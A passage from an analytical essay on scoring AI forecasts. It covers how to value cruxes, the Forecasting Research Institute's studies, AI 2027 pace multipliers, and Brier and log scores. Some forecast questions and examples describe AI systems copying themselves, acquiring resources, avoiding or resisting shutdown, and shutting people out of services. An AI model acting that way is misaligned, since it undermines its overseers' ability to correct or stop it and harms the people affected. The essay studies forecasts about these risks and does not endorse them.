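The original version therefore seems to have been progressive, and the revisions so far seem to have been mostly repairs. The November version could change that soon. Suppose the team gives a 60 percent chance to AI that can replace the best human researchers arriving in 2027, and a rival gives 15 percent. If it arrives that year, the evidence will favor the team's view by a factor of 4. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the evidence will favor the rival's view by a factor of about 2. Moving the date to 2028 would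 not cancel that evidence.

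## Choosing questions that separate rival views

Most questions about AI hardly help distinguish between broad views, so the choice of questions limits what a record can show. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure in advance how useful a question will be in the debate over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Both of its measures start with a larger claim, U, and a possible crux, C, whose answer might change someone's credence in U.

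### Value of information

The value of information of a question is how far its answer should move one person's credence, on average. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the distance between two credences p and q with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is the log score that someone loses on average by forecasting q when the right probability is p. The value of information averages the distance from the old credence over the two possible answers:

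value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U given not-C), P(U))

In the olympiad example, U is scaling sufficiency and the starting credence is 0.40. A gold medal had an 18 percent chance and would triple the odds on the thesis, raising the credence to 0.67, while a failure would lower it to 0.34. The value of information is 0.18 × 0.63 + 0.82 × 0.03, or 0.14 decibans. Learning for certain whether the thesis is true would be worth 2.9 decibans, so the question offered 4.8 percent of the maximum.

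If a yes had been 70 percent likely under the thesis and 60 percent likely under its denial, the question would have provided only 0.8 percent of the maximum expected information, and it would have provided none if the two probabilities had been equal.

McCaslin and colleagues report percentages of the maximum because someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. The measure also gives little weight to alarming events that people consider very unlikely, because it counts each update in proportion to its probability.

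### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination is how far an answer should narrow the disagreement between two people. The disagreement between credences p and q is D(p, q) + D(q, p), which is what each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. Then

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [w × disagreement after a yes + (1 − w) × disagreement after a no]

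where w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means that the answer should widen the disagreement.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues discuss two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. The crux is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world.

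| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22 percent, and the formula gives an expected 5.35 percent reduction in their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points, though averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 1.0.

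This narrowing is consistent with the rule that people can't expect to change their own credence on average. Yael expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points. But Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael's credence to fall to an average of 21.1 percent. Almost all of the expected narrowing comes from Blake's belief that the answer will surprise Yael.

### Conditional trees

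A conditional tree is a diagram of events that may happen on the way to some final outcome, with an updated probability of that outcome after each event. McCaslin and colleagues used such trees to get better questions from experts. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked which possible events by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070 would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely. The team then wrote 75 forecasting questions with fixed criteria.

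Eight raters, all superforecasters or people with a comparable record, spent about a minute on each question and then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated some of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative interview question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. It had 3.6 percent of the maximum value of information, while the best popular question had 0.28 percent and one about language models playing chess had almost none. Among questions resolving later, those from the interviews were eleven times as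 informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The top score for 2030 depends heavily on one rater, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. For that rater, the question scored 25 percent of the maximum. Without this rater's answer, the question's average score falls to about 0.5 percent, and the interview questions' advantage over the popular ones falls to a factor of six or seven.

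The selection of questions also favored the interviews. Most of the 13 questions reached the shortlist because the same superforecasters, or people standing in for the experts, had already rated them highly. The two questions the team drew at random from the lower half of the list scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, no more than the popular questions did. The study therefore supports interviewing experts and then filtering their suggestions, but it doesn't show that a typical interview question is nine times better.

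A question's value depends on whose view it is meant to test. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six answers for each, and often disagreed with the superforecasters. They rated the absence of any aligned human-level AI by 2070 as highly informative, at 15 percent of the maximum, while the superforecasters put it at 0.4 percent. (An aligned AI is one that reliably acts as its developers intend.) The superforecasters learned more from whether extinction-level pathogens would become cheap to make.

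### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes.

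The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. In a closing survey, each group could describe the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. The table gives medians for some of the questions. The last column covers all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

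| Event by 2030 | Concerned: share of maximum value of information | Skeptics: share of maximum | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.4% narrower |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.1% narrower |
| The best results in an AI field suddenly need 100 times less computation | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.4% narrower |
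| The median superforecaster gives AI-caused extinction at least 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.6% narrower |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.1% narrower |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | 10.3% wider |

These scores are low partly because members of each group disagreed with one another about which questions mattered. The median score on each person's best question was 5.3 percent of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the skeptics, about as high as the score for the olympiad question or higher.

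For each group, the most informative crux due by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply defer to their peers. But such questions are poor tests between the two views, because each group largely ignores the other's authorities. If the alignment researchers did not become less worried, the concerned group's estimates would rise slightly and most skeptics' estimates would stay the same.

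The METR crux was the best at narrowing disagreement, mainly because a no would somewhat reassure the concerned group, who would have seen years of progress without these abilities. A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance.

### Would a strong crux already have closed the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to find better cruxes. It suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less.

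This argument assumes that the two people roughly agree on how likely the crux is. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives AI-caused extinction a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it didn't. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99 percent of their disagreement, so two people can share a strong crux even when their forecasts are far apart.

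When two people agree on what each answer would mean,

gap in credence = difference in P(C) × (P(U given C) − P(U given not-C))

For Alice and Bob this is about 0.43 × 0.9, or 39 percentage points. Nearly all of the disagreement between Blake and Yael is about what METR's findings would imply for 2100. If Yael adopted Blake's probability of a yes on the METR crux but kept her own view of what each answer would mean, her credence in a catastrophe would fall only from 22.9 to 21.1 percent. If Blake adopted Yael's probability in the same way, his credence would stay at 0.20 percent. Their different expectations about what METR will find therefore explain less than 2 points of the 22.7-point gap between them.

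A longer-range question has the same problem. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2 percent. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap. But ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some argued that it would show people could control powerful AI, and others argued that it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come. On balance, the answer would widen the disagreement by about 5 percent.

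The participants found questions whose answers they disagreed about, but they rarely agreed on what those answers would mean. One reason may be that people picture different events when they imagine the same question resolving yes. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried forecaster may imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic imagines a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria. More detailed criteria could help forecasters picture the same event.

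Another reason is that events before 2030 may provide little evidence about 2100. Expert ratings in the conditional trees study support this. Experts rated questions for 2050 and 2070 at 5.9 percent of the maximum on average and questions for 2030 at only 0.6 percent. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move.

A question can separate two groups' near-term forecasts without settling their larger dispute. If the METR crux resolved yes, the result would favor the concerned group's median forecast over the skeptics' by a factor of 25, while a no would favor the skeptics' by a factor of 1.3. But even after a yes, the concerned group's median probability of a catastrophe would still be 25 percent and the skeptics' would be 1 percent.

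Several answers together might change a view more than any one of them would. The institute did not ask about combinations, and it says it doesn't know how strongly the cruxes are correlated. Adding up their separate effects would count any shared cause more than once. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.94 percent, and it would rise to about 10 percent if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3 percent if none did.

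### Early answers and actual updates

Most of these cruxes are about whether something will happen by 2030, so they can resolve yes early but can't resolve no until the deadline. A record compiled in 2026 will therefore contain too many yeses, which will make whichever side expected more of them look more accurate than it is. The METR crux could resolve yes at any time, but a no, which would narrow the gap more, can't come until the end of 2030.

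One of the less informative cruxes, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, has probably already resolved yes, because AI has solved several well-known open problems. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 10 percent and the skeptics' was 20 percent, so the result slightly favors the skeptics as forecasters, by a factor of 2. It should hardly change either group's views on catastrophe. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20 percent given a yes and 24 percent given a no, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent given a yes and 0.10 percent given a no.

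All these calculations assume that people will update as they say they will, but there are signs that they may not. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk.

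Extra time to think also changed the answers. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group gave a median probability of catastrophe of 37 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 percent, lower than their estimate without any such events.

Two of the seven superforecasters in the combinations survey had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk since July 2023, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. The remaining five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say recent events or the exercise of thinking through the combinations may have caused the increases, so the increases don't show whether anyone updated as their earlier conditional forecasts implied. The researchers propose asking participants again once the 2030 questions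 have resolved and comparing the new estimates with the ones the trees predicted.

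## Scoring schemes used in practice

People who grade AI forecasts in public usually count hits, measure how far events lag behind a scenario, combine indicators into an index, ask a panel which scenario came true, or average a score over many questions. They rarely calculate Bayes factors. The usual methods are all useful, but most leave out the probability that a rival view gave to the same events.

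### Hit counts

The State of AI Report (2026) ends each annual edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, it grades each one as a hit, partial hit or miss and publishes the reason, never editing the original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were full hits.

A forecaster could get a high hit count by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The authors say they avoid this by choosing mostly unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. But they give no probabilities, so readers can't tell how unlikely the events were. Suppose one view gave each of the 69 events a 50 percent chance, the questions were independent, and partial hits count as misses. If a rival view gave each event a 40 percent chance, the record favors the first view by a factor of 2.2. If the rival gave each event a 20 percent chance, the factor is about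 600,000.

The total also combines predictions on subjects that matter to different views. A correct guess about a merger, for example, should add little support to a thesis about AI capability. With half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report's 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75 percent on what companies would do, 63 percent on research, and 38 percent each on geopolitics and investment, though those last two subjects had only four predictions each.

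A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay forecasting human-level AI by 2027, used different grades. In mid-2026 the grader rated three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The success rate was three out of four if the open and too-early predictions are excluded, and three out of eight if they are included. "On track" is also a forecast of how a prediction will resolve, so a prediction counted as a success may later turn out wrong.

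The one "wrong" verdict was for the claim that openly available models would fade. The grader judged the broad claim that companies could keep their lead by guarding their secrets, although a narrower claim, that the very best models would stay proprietary, had held up. The grader openly defended the broader reading and listed in advance what evidence would change each verdict. To get a Bayes factor, a scorer would still need to know how likely the outcome was under Aschenbrenner's view and under a rival view.

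### Pace multipliers

The *AI 2027* team measures how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. A pace of 1 means AI is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. One simple way to calculate pace is to divide the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time the change took. The scenario, published in April 2025, had the leading company reaching a value of $500 billion after about two months. OpenAI took about six months, a pace of about one third. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with the scenario's $18 billion.

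In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions this way. Averaging within categories first and then across them gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concerned computation, which was mostly on schedule. The team preferred the lower figures because it was much less sure about what AI could do with a given amount of computation than about how much computation there would be. Grouping the seven also partly accounts for their shared causes.

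The team then stretches the rest of the scenario to match:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 1.75 and 2.75 years after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the range mentioned earlier. The team's later range also allows for slower growth in computation and staff. To get it, the team first adjusted its forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown.

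This formula assumes that a delay grows in proportion to time. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that progress was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Events that the scenario placed in January 2027 would happen in February if the delay stayed at one month, but in June if every four months of the scenario took five.

The pace can also change quickly. In early 2026, the team's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research gave a pace of only 17 percent. A grader explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the figure was low mostly because the team had reduced its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, not because the speed-up had grown slowly. The AI Futures Project conceded in a comment that this arguably made the grading too harsh. By November, as described earlier, new evidence had put AI ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure.

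The result also depends on the baseline and on which predictions are counted. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the team had published, which contained an error. In August the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, after dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computation predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but a scorer comparing two views has to keep them, because dropping them leaves out surprisingly slow results such as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

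A pace multiplier scores how accurately a scenario predicted the speed of events, provided that they are heading in the predicted direction. It can't measure a change of direction. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team found a lead of two months at most. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the team saw no sign of that.

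Turning a pace into a Bayes factor requires a probability curve for the pace under each view. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected pace is 100 percent under view A and 50 percent under view B, and that both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A pace of 65 percent then favors B by a factor of 2.2, 75 percent favors neither view, and 84 percent favors A by a factor of 2.1. The choice between averaging by category and by prediction would therefore decide which view the record supports.

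A's curve should also reflect the pace its holders expected, which may be slower than their scenario's. Someone who in April 2025 expected each 2027 milestone to come a year later than in the scenario was predicting a pace of 64 to 73 percent, so 65 percent counts as a success for them.

### Question clusters and indices

A question cluster is a set of small, checkable questions that together bear on a large one. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the example of whether China will become more aggressive. Naval clashes, fishing disputes and defense spending each provide little evidence about this, but several together may provide more. As in his reputational bets, he suggests asking how likely each event would be under each of two rival views. In the most ambitious version, two camps each nominate 10 or 20 questions that they expect to answer better than the other camp. A camp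 wins convincingly if it also does better on its opponents' questions.

This scheme comes closest to producing a Bayes factor, but it needs a way to handle shared causes, since one naval crisis could settle several of the questions about China. Tetlock said at the time that nobody had tried such clusters on a large scale.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe a simplified version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote three scenarios for technology and security in 2025, listed trends that would lead to each one, and chose measurable quantities for each trend. A crowd of forecasters then predicted those quantities. For each quantity, the researchers calculated

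trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

For example, the crowd expected 2021 trade between the United States and China to be $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 of the interval's width, in the direction of less trade.

Trade was one of four measures of tension between the two countries. The others were visas for Chinese workers (1.1), American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). The simple average of all four is 0.6. Page and colleagues show that weighting trade at 50 percent, visas and opinion at 20 percent each, and flights at 10 percent would raise the average to 0.8.

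They did not combine the trends into a score for each scenario, because they thought errors in choosing and weighting the measures would outweigh any insight. Averaging their published figures shows how large those errors could be. In the table, a positive number means the crowd's forecast points towards the scenario.

| Trend | Tension and a weak AI industry | Low tension and a strong AI industry | Tension and a strong AI industry |
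|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tension | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Military AI research spending | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial AI research spending | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skilled migration | +0.3 | −0.3 | not used |
| Remote technology work | −5.2 | +5.2 | not used |
| Simple average | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

The low-tension scenario scores by far the highest, although Page and colleagues judged the other two more likely. Its lead comes entirely from one measure, the number of remote software jobs, which the crowd expected to be far above its earlier trend during the pandemic.

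This kind of index raises a scenario's score when many indicators move toward it, and can alert people to changes early. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Crowd performance analysis* found that the crowd's average error was about half that of the trend projections (0.28 against 0.54). But a departure from trend measures how surprising a change is given the past, not how surprising it is under a particular view. To get a Bayes factor, a scorer would have to wait for the actual figures and compare how probable each scenario had made them. Rising tension fits two of the three scenarios, so it might not help at all in choosing between those two.

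People may also disagree about what a trend means. In a later study, CSET divided 17 experts and policymakers by whether they expected relations between the US military and Silicon Valley to improve. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve relations, but none of the others did. The crowd's forecast could help settle how strong the sector would be, but not how its strength would affect relations.

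### Matching events to a scenario

Another approach is to describe several futures and later ask judges which one came closest. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One survey question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments by itself. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance of being the closest match.

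The survey had asked something else, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

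0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error, under which the best answer is the expected share. Under absolute error, it would have been 20 percent, the share in the more likely case. titotal doubts that many panelists worked this out, and at least one, an experienced forecaster, admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its wording but said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings.

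The institute had a good reason for asking about the panel, because people can count votes and score the forecasts even if they still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. But a forecast of 50 percent could come from someone who is unsure how fast AI will progress and expects a unanimous panel, or from someone who expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens. titotal therefore suggests asking separately for the probability of each scenario, the probability that the panel will choose it, and the share of the panel that would choose it if it happened.

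Answers like these would supply most of the inputs for a Bayes factor. Suppose the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the probability of rapid progress is 80 percent under view A and 10 percent under view B, the probability of a "rapid" verdict is 76 percent under A and 27 percent under B. That verdict favors A by a factor of 2.8, compared with 8 if the panel could never be wrong.

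This scheme rewards a view for getting the overall picture right, even if many details are wrong. But respondents can only choose among the descriptions offered. A commenter on titotal's post argued that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less progress would still have had to choose it as the closest match.

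LEAP panelists also directly estimate the probability that AI will reach various levels of impact by 2040. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that their expectations rose over about nine months. These forecasts show how opinions are changing, but nobody can score them for years.

### Brier and log scores

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts:

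Brier score = average of (probability of yes − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster scores well by being calibrated and by being bold when that is justified. Calibration means that events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever says 60 or 40 percent will score 0.24, while one who only ever says 90 or 10 percent will score 0.09.

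The Brier and log scores disagree on the earlier six-question record. A has a slightly better Brier score, 0.267 against B's 0.276, but B has the better log score. The main reason is question 5, where A gave 90 percent to the wrong answer. A's loss to B on that question is 70 percent as large as A's combined gains on questions 2 and 3 under the Brier score, and 97 percent as large under the log score.

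Tetlock used the Brier score in his tournaments. He compares some other proper scores to capital punishment, because a forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong can never recover. But unlike a difference in log scores, a total Brier score can't be converted into a Bayes factor, so scorers should also publish the individual probabilities.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey that asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65 percent for autonomy. All three ratings rose. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The median forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in two of the three cases, but their Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25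 from forecasting 50 percent every time. They also did slightly worse on the log score, since the product of the probabilities they gave to the three outcomes was 0.94 times the product for constant 50 percent forecasts.

In the same survey, people who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on their predictions about benchmarks related to AI research. Those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

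These averages measure how well the members of each camp forecast, not how probable the results were under each view. Epoch AI notes that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect low scores. Calculating a Bayes factor would require forecasts conditional on each view, and it might show that these benchmark results are only weak evidence about which view is right.

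### What "half right" should mean

Giving half credit for partial hits can considerably change how good a record looks. Of the ten predictions that the State of AI Report made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The score is 20 percent if partial hits get no credit and 45 percent if they get half.

A scorer might apply half credit to probability forecasts by treating a partial hit as an outcome halfway between no and yes. The best forecast would then be 50 percent under the Brier score, and also under the log score if half of the credit goes to yes and half to no. Under the log score, a forecast of either 90 or 10 percent would lose to one of 55 percent by a factor of 1.7. Both scores would favor the forecast closer to 50 percent, whichever way events had leaned.

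How to treat a partly correct prediction depends on why it was only partly correct. The State of AI Report grades a prediction as partly correct when the predicted event happened but its size was different, when the trend was right but another company or country was responsible, or when a quantity approached the predicted threshold without crossing it.

If the forecaster predicted the right trend but named the wrong company, the scorer can score the trend and the company separately. Suppose the trend was 80 percent likely under view A and 40 percent under view B, and both views gave the named company a 50 percent chance of leading it. If the trend appears but another company leads it, the factor is (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 2 in A's favor. A full hit would also have given a factor of 2, because the views agreed about the company, so half credit would understate the evidence.

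When a prediction gets the size wrong or narrowly misses a threshold, the scorer can use each view's probability curve for the quantity. If there are no curves, the scorer can treat "partial" as a third outcome with its own probability. A partial hit can then count for or against a view, depending on the probability each view assigned to it. Suppose view A assigns 60 percent to a hit, 30 percent to a partial hit and 10 percent to a miss. If view B assigns 20, 10 and 70 percent, a partial hit favors A by a factor of 3. If B instead assigns 20, 50 and 30 percent, a partial hit favors B by a factor of about 1.7.

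Sometimes judges disagree about whether an event happened at all. If the scorer thinks there is a probability q that it did, and the dispute itself is equally likely under both views, then

likelihood = q × probability of yes + (1 − q) × probability of no

When q is 0.5, the likelihood is 0.5 under every view, so the question doesn't change the odds. When q is 0.8, the question shifts the odds by a factor of 1.4 toward a view that implied 90 percent over one that implied 55 percent, compared with a factor of 1.6 for a clear yes.

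### A combined procedure

The sound parts of these schemes fit together in five steps.

1. Each camp nominates questions it expects to answer better than its rival, and the two camps group questions that share a cause.
2. Before any question resolves, the camps agree on the probability of every answer under each view, including partial answers. They use curves for numerical questions.
3. Outside judges resolve the questions and publish their reasons. Questions stay on the list after they resolve, and unresolved ones count for nothing yet.
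4. The scorer calculates one Bayes factor for each group, allowing for its shared cause, and multiplies the factors. If a choice of grouping or wording is arbitrary, the scorer reports the result under each reasonable option.
5. The scorer reports the pace of events separately, as a guide to which version of a view to believe and what dates to expect.

The main drawback is the effort of setting the probabilities. For 15 questions with three possible answers each, two views need 60 separate probabilities, before accounting for links between the questions. Agreeing on these takes far longer than marking predictions right or wrong, and critics grading an old essay may have no one to agree on them with.

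Prominent commentators also have little reason to take part. Tetlock observes that their followers already expect them to win, so even winning would realistically do nothing for their reputation. A scorer who goes ahead without them has to guess what their view implies, and should publish those guesses early enough for them to object before the questions resolve.

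## Whether near-term accuracy says anything about long-run claims

Even a perfectly scored record covers only the past few years, while most broad views about AI concern the decades ahead. A near-term record can support a long-run claim in two ways. It supports the claim directly when the results were more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, as in "Scaling predicted these test scores, so scaling is probably sufficient." It can also serve as a track record, showing that certain people who believe the claim judge well, as in "She has been right about AI for years, and she fears a catastrophe by 2100."

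### What each route needs

Near-term results usually affect a long-run claim L through some claim M in between. L might be that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and M that AI will advance quickly in the 2020s. If the results favor M over its denial by a factor F, and bear on L only through M, then

factor for L = (a × F + 1 − a) ÷ (b × F + 1 − b)

where a is the probability of M if L is true and b is its probability if L is false. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.4. However large F becomes, the factor for L can't exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2, because fast progress is fairly likely even in a world without a catastrophe. The direct route therefore fails when M says little about L, however well the near-term forecasts did. It also fails when the forecasts came from trend lines that people who reject L accept too.

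Forecasters' track records can be evidence about a long-run claim even if the near-term questions have no logical link to it. For this to work, their scores must reflect skill more than luck, the skill must extend to claims about distant decades, and good forecasters must believe the claim more often than poor ones do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes its subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", so people can seldom check whether the skill extends that far.

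How much weight a strong near-term record adds to someone's long-run beliefs depends on whether good near-term judgment extends to the long run. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good judge has a 70 percent chance of believing a long-run claim if it is true and 30 percent if it is false, while a poor judge has a 50 percent chance either way. If someone has an even chance of being a good judge, their belief in the claim multiplies its odds by 1.5. If a strong record raises that chance to 80 percent, the multiplier rises to 1.9. But if good near-term judgment has a one in four chance of extending to the long run, the same record raises the multiplier only from 1.11 to 1.17.

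Using the same results as evidence both for a thesis about AI and for its supporters' good judgment risks counting them twice. Someone who expects fast AI progress will score well in a fast year, even with ordinary judgment. Once those results have raised credence in the thesis, they provide little further evidence that its supporters judge well. The supporters' forecasts on unrelated subjects are a better test of their judgment.

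### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. Participants made short-, medium- and long-run forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

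By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

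| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But one cause, such as unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, could explain all four. In the extreme case, they count as a single result, and the evidence favors the experts by only about 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. This lower range seems closer to the truth, because benchmark scores tend to rise together.

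The choice between these figures matters little for a claim about catastrophe. With the values of a and b above, a factor of 65 in favor of fast progress becomes a factor of 2.0 in favor of a catastrophe, and a factor of 3 becomes 1.4. A 5 percent credence in a catastrophe would rise to about 9 percent with the first factor and 7 percent with the second. Even these updates assume that the experts' forecasts were what fast progress implied and the superforecasters' were what slow progress implied, when each group's forecasts probably blended several views.

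The experts did badly too. Multiplying their four probabilities gives the combined result a chance of about 1 in 500, and someone who had said 50 percent each time would have given it a chance 31 times higher. Allowing for a shared cause would shrink this gap as well. The results favor the view that progress would be faster than either group expected.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the experts expected 600,000, and the actual figure was 10,000. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less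 accurate on climate technology, so the AI experts' lead may come more from optimism about technology than from better judgment.

Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate, with a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which was not statistically significant. Both the experts and the superforecasters were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

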